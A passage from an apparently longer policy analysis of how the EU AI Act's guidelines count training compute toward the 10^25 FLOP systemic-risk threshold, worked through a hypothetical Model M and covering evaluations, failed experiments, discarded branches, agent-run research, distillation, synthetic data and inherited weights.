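or 0.2% of pre-training. Agents' transcripts can be long enough for the work that the simple formula omits to double this figure, which would still leave it below half a percent. To use up the 3.7×10^24 FLOP between Model M and the threshold, the developer would have to run about 26 trillion tokens of tests, more than 10,000 times the leaderboard's total.

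Some tests cost much more per task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, gives several examples. In MLE-Bench, an agent has to train its own models for 75 machine-learning competitions, and one pass takes 1,800 GPU-hours. The chips used are slower than an H100, but even an H100 running at peak speed for that long would perform only 6.4×10^21 FLOP, about 0.1% of Model M's pre-training compute. PaperBench, in which an agent replicates 20 research papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per evaluation.

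Repetition can multiply these costs. Developers repeat tests because a single run can overstate an agent's reliability. On one agent benchmark in the Hugging Face article, a success rate of 60% on a single run fell to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times out of eight. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. The article also describes Pythia, a family of 16 research models, each released with 154 checkpoints. Evaluating all 2,464 checkpoints may cost more than training the models did. That is possible for small models, but Model M would have to process 45 trillion tokens in tests before testing used as much compute as its training on 15 trillion tokens. The article calls evaluation a rounding error for language models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train.

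The share will probably grow. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute. A test with a low limit can therefore understate what a model can do, which gives a careful developer good reason to run longer tests. But even a hundredfold increase over 10^11 tokens would add only 1.4×10^24 FLOP to Model M's total if this compute counted, and the model would still be below the threshold.

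### Whether counting safety tests would discourage them

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, favour counting all upstream compute, including ordinary testing, but exempting work that only reduces risk. They worry that without the exemption, a developer near a threshold would test less. It covers both tests for national security risks and fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse criminal requests, provided the work doesn't also make the model more capable.

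The incentive is real but weak. Evaluation on the scale of 10^11 tokens could put a developer over the threshold only if its other compute was already within about 0.15% of it, and nobody can estimate a total that precisely. Counting all safety work would matter somewhat more. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the AI company Anthropic used about 6% of its research and development compute for safety work in one week of July 2026. If Model M's developer had used three times the pre-training run's compute for all its research and training, 6% of that total would be 1.1×10^24 FLOP.

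A better argument for excluding this compute is one of principle. The AI Act requires providers above the threshold to run such tests, so it would be perverse if running them voluntarily on a smaller model pushed a developer over the threshold and made it subject to the same duties.

Casper and colleagues recognise that companies may present capability work as safety work ("safetywashing"). They would therefore require developers to submit an itemised report that describes each activity, shows how its compute was calculated and gives evidence for any claim that it only reduced risk. An auditor could then check the claim. Erben and colleagues object that safety training can also raise capabilities and that an exemption for safety work would make the total a less coherent measure.

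That objection is much weaker when applied to tests. The Commission's rule is easier to apply here than an exemption for safety work, because it leaves out all tests and counts all fine-tuning, whatever their purpose. Nobody has to decide whether a test of programming skill is really a test for cyberattack risk. The drawback is that training a model to refuse dangerous requests counts like any other training, but this seems acceptable because such fine-tuning usually uses little compute.

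### Failed experiments and discarded samples

Experiments raise a harder problem, because a failed experiment can differ very little from a wasteful success. In the Commission's example, all 100 samples count because the developer trains on 10 of them, but none would count if the experiment had failed and the developer had discarded them all.

For Model M's trillion tokens of exercises, the difference is 1.4×10^23 FLOP. Keeping a few samples from a disappointing batch adds the whole batch's compute to the total, so a developer close to the threshold might throw away useful data.

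Treating rejected samples as necessary makes sense within one batch, but it is less helpful when a developer tries several methods. Suppose the trillion tokens came from five ways of prompting a model, with 200 billion tokens each, and only the fifth produced anything usable. One could describe this as a single project with a lot of discarded data and count 1.4×10^23 FLOP, or as four failed experiments and one success and count 2.8×10^22. The failures may have been as necessary as the 90 rejected samples, since the developer found the fifth method by seeing what was wrong with the other four.

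The two cases differ in what the developer carried over from the failures. Sorting good samples from bad ones produces the training set, and a program can do it without anyone understanding why the good ones are better. From the four failed methods, the developer took only an idea about what to try next. A workable reading is to count the compute for everything generated by a method whose output went into training, and leave out methods whose output the developer discarded entirely. That would give 2.8×10^22 FLOP here.

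This reading depends on the developer defining its methods honestly. If each slight change of prompt counted as a new method, almost any rejected sample could be counted as part of a failed experiment. The Commission's wording also requires both that the experiment fails and that the developer discards the results. A developer that calls an experiment a failure but adds its data to the training mix hasn't discarded the results.

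### How much compute experiments take

Experiments use far more compute than tests do. Before an expensive training run, developers compare data mixtures, model designs and training settings on smaller models, since a mistake in the main run could waste months. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas describes such experiments as essential before developers commit to a long pre-training run.

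Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives an idea of how three companies divide that spending between final training runs and other R&D. The last column below applies each company's ratio to Model M, assuming that a dollar buys the same number of FLOP in either kind of work.

| Company and period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs | Other compute for Model M at the same ratio |
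|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | 5.9×10^25 FLOP |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 2.2×10^25 FLOP |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 4.5×10^25 FLOP |

These figures probably overestimate the excluded compute. Chips tend to sit idle more often during research, while engineers fix errors or wait between runs, so a dollar spent on research buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. The remainder also includes synthetic data generation, some of which counts under the EU rules.

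The inputs are uncertain too. Epoch AI built the OpenAI figure from press reports about documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which turned the $1 billion into $2 billion of spending in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai reported their totals when they listed their shares in Hong Kong, so those are firmer, but the cost of the final runs is still an estimate. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models. OpenAI's spending has also changed a great deal since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, so the old split may no longer hold.

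A cautious assumption for Model M is that experiments took twice as much compute as pre-training:

2 × (6.3×10^24) = 1.26×10^25 FLOP

MiniMax's ratio would give this figure if a dollar of research bought a little under 60% as many operations as a dollar of final training. The experiments alone exceed the EU threshold. Pre-training brings the total to 1.89×10^25 FLOP, and evaluation at 10^11 tokens is less than a thousandth of that.

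If the Commission counted research at this level, a developer would reach 10^25 FLOP with a pre-training run of 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The exclusion therefore determines the legal status of models with pre-training runs between roughly 3×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Counting the compute used for testing would change the status of almost none of these models.

### Discarded branches and the risk of gaming

With so much compute at stake, the exclusion is an obvious place to hide some. Casper and colleagues object in particular to leaving out discarded branches, which are versions of a model that a developer trains for a while and then abandons. They argue that exclusions of this kind would let developers omit "substantial portions of their development process from oversight". (One of the three works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation.)

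After pre-training, Model M's developer could run eight versions of post-training with different settings, each taking 5×10^23 FLOP, and release the best. If all eight count, they would add 4×10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 1.03×10^25, just above the threshold. If only the released version counts, the total would be 6.8×10^24.

The Frontier Model Forum would leave out the other seven. Erben and colleagues would too, because they see experimental branches as advancing the field in general rather than contributing to one model, much as every new model uses insights from earlier work.

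This is persuasive for basic research, since any division of its compute among models would be arbitrary. Suppose that Model M's 1.26×10^25 FLOP of experiments served several models equally. With three models, each would be assigned 4.2×10^24 FLOP, and Model M's total would be 1.05×10^25, which is over the threshold. The developer could then bring Model M under the threshold by announcing a fourth model, which would reduce each share to 3.15×10^24 and Model M's total to 9.45×10^24.

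Counting research would also penalise whoever did it first. If two developers train identical models, the one that worked out how to do it will generally have the larger total, because a company that follows the leaders can read their papers, study their models and skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in their data and found it at MiniMax, whose share for final runs is the highest, but not clearly at Z.ai. Three companies are too few to settle the matter.

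None of this helps much with the eight post-training runs. They are easy to assign to a model, since all of them began from Model M's weights and the developer made them to decide which version of Model M to release. The Commission's treatment of synthetic data points toward counting all eight, because a developer that picks the best of eight samples has to count the compute for all eight. The Commission's list includes exploratory research and failed data experiments but does not explicitly include discarded branches, so a provider that leaves out the seven losing runs is relying on a generous reading of "lessons learnt by humans".

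Picking the best of several runs improves capability less than the compute used suggests. Suppose the eight runs differ only by chance, and their benchmark scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the eight would then score, on average, about 1.4 points above the mean. With 80 runs, the advantage would be about 2.4 points, for ten times the compute. Picking the best run is an inefficient substitute for training, and a developer that only wanted to stay below a threshold would usually do better to spend its money on data.

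Runs that differ by design are more valuable, and the developer may learn something from them that improves all later versions. But the more it learns, the more the work resembles ordinary research, which nobody can sensibly divide between models. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research is a grey area and propose no way to divide it. They rely on itemised reports to show a developer's choices.

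A narrower exclusion would solve most of the problem. The Commission could continue to leave out research on separate, smaller models, but count every run that starts from the released model's weights and produces another candidate for release. This rule would add 3.5×10^24 FLOP in the example and almost nothing for a developer that trains one version. When a training run becomes unstable, engineers often go back to an earlier checkpoint and try again. The rule would need an exception for the abandoned steps, because they neither produce a rival version nor add capability.

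### When AI agents do the research

The phrase "lessons learnt by humans" implies that a person interprets an experiment before it affects the model. This is becoming less certain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In September 2026 the company began publishing figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint reports that Claude models led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

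An experiment from April 2026 is an example of such work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open-ended problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, shared their findings in a common forum and tried again, for a combined 800 hours. They closed 97% of the task's performance gap, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. The compute cost about $18,000. At $2 an hour for an H100, that would buy at most 3.2×10^22 FLOP, or 0.5% of Model M's pre-training compute.

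People set that problem and read the results, so the exclusion clearly covers the work. Suppose instead that agents at Model M's developer test a hundred data mixtures on small models, pick the best and change the settings of the main run, and that no person looks at the comparison. The experiments have improved Model M, but no human has learned anything from them. On a literal reading, the exclusion doesn't cover this compute, so it counts toward the total under the general rule.

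The literal reading has odd results. It would count compute used by simple programs that try many training settings and keep the best, with no person studying each trial. Developers have long used such programs. The AI Office's April 2025 draft explicitly excluded this kind of search, and the Commission probably did not mean to bring it back in through the word "humans". A company that replaced its researchers with agents would also report more compute, even if it ran the same experiments and got the same model.

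On another reading, the exclusion for "lessons learnt by humans" covers anything that reaches the model as knowledge about how to train it, and an experiment's compute counts only if the experiment also supplies data or weights. Erben and colleagues' criteria would mostly give this result, since they don't depend on whether a person or a program does the learning. If an agent compared data mixtures on small models, its compute would stay out of the total. If it kept adjusting Model M's training data to the model's current weaknesses, it would be doing active learning, and its compute would count.

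The case for the literal reading is that autonomous research may itself enhance capabilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the gain to AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If compute can now produce better models with hardly any human thought, a total that omits the compute used for this research is a worse guide to capability than it was when the Commission wrote the list.

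But a company could easily meet a test that depends on human learning without anyone learning much. It could have an employee read a one-page summary and approve the agents' choice, and then say that a human had learned the lesson. The Commission would have to decide how much understanding is enough, and it could hardly measure an employee's understanding.

The agents use compute for their own inference as well as for the experiments they run. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. If each were a copy of Model M that processed 50 tokens a second, together they would use 6.6×10^24 FLOP in a year, slightly more than Model M's pre-training. Much of that work would serve other models or the company's products, so dividing it up poses the same problem as it does for human research.

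For now, most providers can fairly argue that people still learn from the experiments, because people supervise the agents that run them. That argument will weaken as people check less. On the literal reading, if the experiments used twice as much compute as the pre-training run, Model M would pass 10^25 FLOP once agents ran about 30% of them without anyone learning from the results.

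## Parent models in distillation and the data they produce

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a usually larger parent model, which engineers more often call the teacher. The European Commission lets providers leave the parent's training compute out of the student's total, but they must count the compute used to run the parent. If the parent is large, running it can take more compute than training the student.

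### Logits, sampled text and joint training

At every position in a text, a language model calculates a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, which often holds 100,000 tokens or more. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. To distil with logits, the developer runs the parent over a text and trains the student to match the parent's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. If the text is "she poured the tea into the cup", the parent might give "cup" 60%, "mug" 20% and "carburettor" almost nothing at the last position, so the student also learns that "mug" was a reasonable guess.

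Ordinary training and distillation reduce the same kind of error,

−Σ p(a) log q(a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary and q(a) is the student's probability for that token. In ordinary training, p(a) is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others. In distillation, p(a) is the parent's probability. Developers can also blend the two. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, point out that researchers don't agree on why this works. One explanation is that the parent's ranking of the wrong answers carries information that the text alone doesn't.

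In a simpler method, the student trains on text sampled from the parent, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, as it would on any other text. The student learns less from each token because it isn't trained on the parent's probabilities, but the developer needs only the parent's answers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives the example of Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

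Epoch AI uses "distillation" only for training on a parent model's logits and treats training on its sampled text as a separate method. The Commission doesn't define the word, which could matter because its exclusion covers only parent models "used in distillation". But its rule on synthetic data counts only the forward passes that generated the data, so the compute used to train the model that wrote the text is very probably excluded, whether or not training on that text counts as distillation.

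Parent and student can also train at the same time, which engineers call codistillation. The parent already makes a forward pass over each batch for its own training, and the logits from that pass can also serve as the student's targets. According to Epoch AI, Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from the larger Behemoth, and used codistillation for the mid-sized one, Maverick.

### What each part costs

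Busbridge and colleagues split the compute behind a distilled model into three parts. With the usual approximation of 2 FLOP per parameter per token for a forward pass, their formula becomes

C ≈ 6PD + 2QD + 6QT

where P is the number of parameters in the student, D the number of tokens it trains on, Q the number of parameters in the parent and T the number of tokens the parent trained on. The terms are the compute for training the student, running the parent over the student's text, and training the parent.

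Suppose Model M learns from a dense parent with 400 billion parameters that trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training the parent took 4.8×10^25 FLOP, which the Commission excludes. Model M's own training takes 6.3×10^24. If the developer computes the parent's logits for all 15 trillion of Model M's tokens, running the parent takes

2 × (400×10^9) × (15×10^12) = 1.2×10^25 FLOP

This alone exceeds the threshold, and it brings Model M's total to 1.83×10^25. A forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training takes 6, so running a parent takes more compute than training the student whenever the parent has more than three times as many parameters. Model M would reach the threshold once its developer had computed logits for about 4.6 trillion tokens.

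Sampling text usually takes much less compute, because the parent generates only part of the student's training data. Generating 1 trillion tokens takes 8×10^23 FLOP. The table below compares several ways of using the same parent. Model M trains on 15 trillion tokens in every row except the last, where it trains on only 1 trillion because it starts from a cut-down copy of the parent's weights.

| How the developer uses the parent | Parent's compute that counts | Model M's total |
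|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens of sampled text, publicly accessible | None | 6.3×10^24 FLOP |
| 1 trillion tokens of sampled text, kept private | 8×10^23 FLOP | 7.1×10^24 FLOP |
| Logits for 4 trillion tokens | 3.2×10^24 FLOP | 9.5×10^24 FLOP |
| Logits for all 15 trillion tokens | 1.2×10^25 FLOP | 1.83×10^25 FLOP |
| Pruned copy of the parent's weights, plus logits for 1 trillion tokens | 4.88×10^25 FLOP | 4.92×10^25 FLOP |

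These figures would be much lower with a mixture-of-experts parent. If the parent used only 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters on each token, computing the logits for all 15 trillion tokens would take 1.2×10^24 FLOP. Model M's total would then be 7.5×10^24 FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

### Whether logits are synthetic data

The Commission's rule on private synthetic data doesn't mention logits. A developer with 1.2×10^25 FLOP at stake could argue that synthetic data means text, images or code, and that logits are only labels on data that already exists.

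That argument probably wouldn't help the developer much. The exclusion covers only the compute used to train a parent, so the general rule still applies to the compute used to run one, even if logits aren't data. The student's error at every position depends on the parent's probabilities, so running the parent probably contributes to the student's parameter updates at least as directly as any other compute outside the student's own training. Erben and colleagues also count this compute, listing distillation with "soft labels", another name for the parent's probabilities, among the processes that belong in the total.

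Their reason, that other models couldn't easily reuse what the parent produces, is less convincing. A parent's logits for a fixed text don't depend on the student, so a developer could store them and train ten students on them. Busbridge and colleagues treat storage for reuse as one of their standard scenarios. By Erben and colleagues' test, stored logits look more like a dataset, which they would leave out of the count. The test works better when the parent scores text the student has just written, because those logits depend on the student's current state.

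Storage is also a practical problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per score, the logits for 15 trillion tokens would fill about 3 million terabytes. Developers can instead keep only the scores of the most likely tokens, or compute the logits during training and discard them. The compute is the same either way, so it would be strange for the legal result to depend on whether the developer saved the logits.

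Codistillation is the hardest case, because a single forward pass both trains the parent and produces the student's targets. The exclusion for training parents and the rule that compute directly contributing to the student's updates must count both seem to apply. If Model M trained alongside the 400-billion-parameter parent, the choice between them would decide whether 1.2×10^25 FLOP went into its total. Even if the pass would have happened anyway, that alone wouldn't keep it out of the total, as with red-teaming transcripts that become training data. The cautious reading counts the forward passes over the text that the student trains on and leaves out the parent's backward passes.

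### Public and private synthetic data

The Commission leaves out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell such data from other text. The wording also seems to cover a developer's own published data, and it doesn't specify when the data must become accessible. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter parent writes 5 trillion tokens for Model M, which takes 4×10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.03×10^25. If the developer publishes the data on the day it releases Model M, the total arguably falls back to 6.3×10^24. Few companies would give competitors 5 trillion tokens of good training text just to avoid the extra duties, but one that publishes its data anyway benefits without doing anything extra. Casper and colleagues exempt open resources in general, but suggest limiting this benefit by letting regulators count anything that the developer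 itself released shortly before work on the model began, for example within six months.

The exception makes little sense for logits. A file with thousands of scores for every token is easy to distinguish from an ordinary web page. If logits are synthetic data, publishing them would exempt the compute under the exception's wording, but the Commission's stated reason would not apply.

Generating synthetic data can account for a sizeable part of a model's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with the stronger model GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. At that ratio, synthetic data would add 1.6×10^24 FLOP to Model M's compute, bringing its total to 7.9×10^24 FLOP. The added compute would be enough for the parent in the example to generate about 2 trillion tokens. Epoch AI describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme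 case.

Models also produce training material other than text for the student to copy. For Kimi K2, a Chinese model, they generated practice environments with tools, tasks and rules for marking the results. Developers also use models to rate and filter text that people wrote. Epoch AI argues that rules based on counting FLOP don't capture such work neatly. In the EU, the general rule on contribution seems to cover both uses, since no exclusion mentions them. Rating 100 trillion tokens of raw text would take 2×10^23 FLOP with a model of 1 billion parameters and 1.4×10^25 with one the size of Model M, so developers have good reason to use small filters whatever the law requires.

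### When the student inherits weights

A developer can start a student model from part of the parent instead of from random weights. One way is pruning, which means removing the layers or connections that matter least and then retraining what remains, often on the parent's logits. Nvidia made its Minitron models this way. Meta pruned the two smallest Llama 3.2 models from a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and trained them on logits from that model and from one with 70 billion.

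In such cases, the rule on inherited weights brings the parent's training compute back into the total. Of the two Llama parents, the 8-billion-parameter model's training compute would count because the students inherited some of its weights, but the 70-billion-parameter model's would not, because the students only learned from its outputs.

In the table, the pruned version of Model M requires 1.2×10^24 FLOP of new work and has a total of 4.92×10^25. The version that starts from scratch and learns from logits requires 1.83×10^25 FLOP of new work, which is also its total. The difference in totals is defensible, because inherited weights carry over the results of the parent's training directly, while a new student has to learn them again. But the lower total gives a developer a legal reason to choose the second method, even though it uses about 15 times as much new compute.

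The Commission sets no minimum for how much a student must inherit from its parent before the parent's compute counts. Suppose Model M's developer copied only the parent's table of token representations, around 1% of the weights, and trained everything else from scratch. Read literally, the rule still adds all 4.8×10^25 FLOP of the parent's compute to Model M's total. Adding a proportional share would be fairer, but the exact share would be hard to justify because some weights matter far more than others.

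Developers can also start a larger model from the weights of a small trained one. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute, depending on the technique. They worried that a developer might grow a model in steps, each below the threshold. The EU's rule on inherited weights mostly addresses this, because the compute for training the small model and for growing it both count.

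Merged models can share a pre-training run, which raises the question of how many times to count it. Suppose the developer makes four copies of Model M, gives each 5×10^23 FLOP of specialised training, and averages their weights. Adding up the full training of all four gives 2.72×10^25 FLOP, which counts the pre-training run four times. Erben and colleagues would count it once and add the specialised training, for a total of 8.3×10^24 FLOP. The Commission doesn't address the overlap, but counting the run once is the only sensible reading, since the developer never performed the other 1.89×10^25 FLOP.

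Erben and colleagues are more lenient when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of separately trained models. If ten models each took 10^25 FLOP, they would count only the largest, because combining models mostly pools abilities the models already have. They admit that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule requires counting all 10^26 FLOP, which is harder to evade but may overstate what the combined model can do.

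### When parent and student are the same model

In self-distillation, a model learns from its own outputs. If Model M generates many solutions to a set of problems and then trains on the correct ones, the forward passes used to generate all the solutions count. The exclusion only keeps Model M's pre-training from being counted twice.

The exclusion has a larger effect when a new student starts from scratch. Suppose the finished Model M provides logits for a second model of the same size, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens. The second model's training takes 6.3×10^24 FLOP and the logits take 2.1×10^24, for a total of 8.4×10^24. The second model could then provide logits for a third, and so on. After five generations the developer would have used 4×10^25 FLOP, but the newest model's reported total would still be 8.4×10^24. Busbridge and colleagues found students that outperformed their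 parents, but there is little reason to expect large gains generation after generation.

However, the Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and it names distillation among the techniques that make one model hard to separate from the next. On the reading that fits the text better, a student with a large pre-training run of its own is a new model, because a model's life begins with that run, while a student that starts from the parent's weights and is only briefly retrained is a version of the parent. On a broader reading, a student would be a later version of its parent whenever the same company made both. The parent's compute would then count, and the exclusion would help only when another company made the parent.

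The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines as requiring distilled and quantised versions of a model to include the compute used to create the original. (Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer digits.) It says this about the 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models, without citing a paragraph. The firm is surely right about quantised versions, since they keep the original's weights, and probably right about pruned students too.

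The Commission's text suggests, contrary to DLA Piper's reading, that a student trained from scratch does not inherit its parent's training compute. Below the systemic-risk level, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model in question, and the parent's training updated the parent, not the student. At the higher level, it explicitly excludes the training of parent models. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters trains from scratch on 1 trillion tokens that Model M generated. Its own training takes 6×10^21 FLOP, well below the 10^23 criterion. On DLA Piper's reading, it would inherit Model M's 6.3×10^24 FLOP and easily meet the criterion. That reading is safer for a company that wants to avoid surprises, but it describes the Commission's text poorly.

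### How much distillation saves

The exclusion matters most if distillation produces a better model for the same counted compute. Busbridge and colleagues tested this with parents and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's error, usually to within about 1%, from the student's size, the number of tokens it trains on and the parent's error.

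Whether distillation gives a better model than ordinary training depends on whether the parent's training compute is counted. If a developer has to train a parent for a single student, ordinary training with the same total compute always gives a better model. If the parent already exists or has other uses, distillation gives a better student up to some amount of compute, which grows with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up. The Commission counts the compute used to run the parent but not the compute used to train it. A developer can therefore use distillation to get a better model for the same reported total. For a single student, this advantage would disappear if the parent's training counted.

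These experiments were far below the threshold in scale. Training their largest model on their longest dataset would have taken about 4×10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used for Model M's pre-training, so the formula's predictions at larger scales are extrapolations. For a student with more than about 10 billion parameters and a total budget of at least 10^25 FLOP, the formula suggests dividing the compute about equally between training the student, running the parent and training the parent. A developer that split its compute this way would leave about a third of it out of the count.

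Busbridge and colleagues also observed that when the parent is too far ahead, the student can't imitate it well and ends up worse than it would with a weaker parent. Results outside their experiments mostly favour distillation. They cite Google's Gemma and Gemini, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's models as families in which distillation beat ordinary pre-training, and one 2024 study that found the reverse.

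Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related techniques can reduce the compute needed for a given capability by up to a factor of about ten. Their evidence for tenfold savings in language models is weak. Much of it compares the sizes of student and parent models, which doesn't show how much compute an equally capable model would need without distillation. In one comparison that does show this, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. The evidence for tenfold savings is stronger in reinforcement learning, where an agent trained with help from earlier agents needed about a tenth of the usual number of steps.

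Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of its parent's capabilities with 3% of the compute. But its developers started it from half of the parent's layers, so the EU's rule on inherited weights would count all of the parent's training compute.

### The distillation loophole

Casper and colleagues use the term "distillation loophole" for training a student model efficiently on a parent model's outputs without counting the compute used to train the parent. They warn that accounting standards that leave this loophole open may be of very limited use.

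For Model M, counting the compute used to run the parent closes much of the loophole but not all of it. The 400-billion-parameter parent pushes Model M over the threshold if it provides logits for every token. The developer could instead use the same 4.8×10^25 FLOP to train a parent with 100 billion parameters on 80 trillion tokens. The logits would then take only 3×10^24 FLOP, and Model M's total would be 9.3×10^24, just under the threshold. The developer would lose very little by doing this. A widely used scaling formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 predicts errors for the two parents that differ by less than 0.2%, and Busbridge and colleagues found that a parent's size affects the student only through the parent's error. The main obstacle is finding 80 trillion tokens of good text. Since only the compute used to run a parent counts, a developer near the threshold has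 a reason to train smaller parents for longer.

DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known example of the loophole, but a weaker one. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from its more powerful reasoning model, R1, while V3's widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out R1's training. But DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to a copy of V3's own pre-trained base model, then used R1's outputs to improve V3. The budget already includes that pre-training, which is by far the most expensive step.

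DeepSeek's budget for V3 leaves out the reinforcement learning used to make R1. Epoch AI estimates that this training took one-fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training for R1-Zero, an early version of R1. At the same price per FLOP, that would be a little over $1 million. DeepSeek's figure for R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, is lower, at $294,000. Leaving out either amount would not make the project look "far less costly than it was in actuality", as Casper and colleagues put it. Research and trial runs are probably a much larger omission, and DeepSeek states in its V3 report that the budget excludes them.

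Counting the parent wouldn't have put V3 over the EU threshold either. According to DeepSeek, V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Adding one-fifth for the reinforcement learning brings the total to 4.0×10^24. Adding R1's entire training history to V3's 3.3×10^24 would count the base model's pre-training twice, and the total would still be 7.3×10^24. The example shows how double counting can happen when a company's models develop from one another. It is less useful for understanding the case where the loophole matters, which is a student with a separate, much larger parent.

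### From the draft to the final text

Casper and colleagues describe the Commission's April 2025 draft as supporting their view that the training of parents should count, but the draft doesn't mention distillation or teacher models. The AI Office included the training of any model whose weights a new model reuses. It excluded earlier work, however, and that exclusion would most naturally have covered a parent finished before the student's run began. A reader could still argue that the parent's training fed directly into the student's.

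The AI Office made no exception for public synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a consultation response filed in the German parliament's lobby register, asks the Commission to drop the tracking of synthetic data compute altogether. It argues that a whole generated dataset rarely ends up in the final training mix, and that isolating the compute behind the part that does is technically infeasible. The Commission instead counts the compute for rejected samples too, which makes the task easier because a developer only has to add up everything it generated. The response makes no request about the training of parent models, so it doesn't explain why the guidelines exclude that training.

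### Parents that the developer rents or never releases

A developer that uses another company's model through a paid interface usually gets text without full logits and doesn't know the parent model's size. Erben and colleagues note that compute is difficult to measure from hardware records when someone else owns the hardware. The parent's forward passes still count if the resulting data is private.

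A rough estimate is good enough in most cases. Suppose Model M's developer buys 100 billion tokens at $10 per million, for a total of $1 million, and the hidden parent is the 400-billion-parameter model. The forward passes took 8×10^22 FLOP. The developer could estimate this compute from the price, as Casper and colleagues suggest. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at peak speed, $1 million would buy 1.8×10^24 FLOP, more than 20 times the true figure. This error would raise Model M's estimated total from 6.4×10^24 to 8.1×10^24 FLOP, which is still within the 30% margin the Commission allows.

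Pistillo and Villalobos describe a more worrying arrangement, in which a developer trains an "incognito" parent above the threshold but sells only the student. The student's total excludes the compute used to train the parent, and the parent might also escape regulation because it is never put on the market.

The Commission regards a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. Model M wouldn't exist in the same form without its parent, so the developer may have duties for the parent too. The developer could object that the parent was needed to make the product, not to provide it, since Model M would still work if the parent were deleted. The question is unsettled, although recital 97 of the Act supports the Commission's position. Under that recital, some purely internal uses are exempt, but models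 with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. To enforce any duties for the parent, the regulator would have to know that it exists.

### Two remedies and the case against them

Pistillo and Villalobos propose applying the stricter duties to any distilled model whose parent is above the threshold. As an alternative, they suggest lowering the threshold for distilled models in line with the compute saved, so that a tenfold saving would lower the EU threshold to 10^24 FLOP. Either proposal would cover Model M, given the parent in the example.

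There is less reason to adopt the lower threshold. It depends on the doubtful tenfold figure. With the 60% saving from the direct comparison instead, the threshold would be 4×10^24 FLOP, and Model M would still be above it. The reduced threshold would also be the same whether the parent was a weak model or the best in the world, and whether the developer trained on a few thousand of another model's answers or used logits throughout.

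A rule based on the parent's status would be easier to apply. It avoids double counting, because nobody adds the parent's FLOP to anything. It also mostly solves the traceability problem. A developer that rents a parent can't find out how much compute went into it, but the Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and the developer could check whether the parent is on it. New York's legislators have already written a clause on distilled models. The rule would need a minimum amount of distillation, since otherwise a small model trained on a single batch of answers from a leading chatbot would fall under the strictest duties.

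There is also a case for exempting a weaker student from a full risk assessment if its parent has already had one. According to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, the third draft of the EU's code of practice for these models had a category of "safely derived models", which could include distilled ones. Their providers could skip repeated safety work if the original model had passed and the new one scored no higher on benchmarks of general ability. This makes sense for a small student of an assessed parent, but it doesn't help with an incognito parent, because neither model has been assessed. The European Commission would then have to rely on its power to designate the student individually.

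## Reward models and value functions

In reinforcement learning, another model often scores the language model's attempts. The European Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train such auxiliary models. Its guidelines don't mention the compute used to run them, though running a reward model usually takes more compute than training it.

### One step of reinforcement learning

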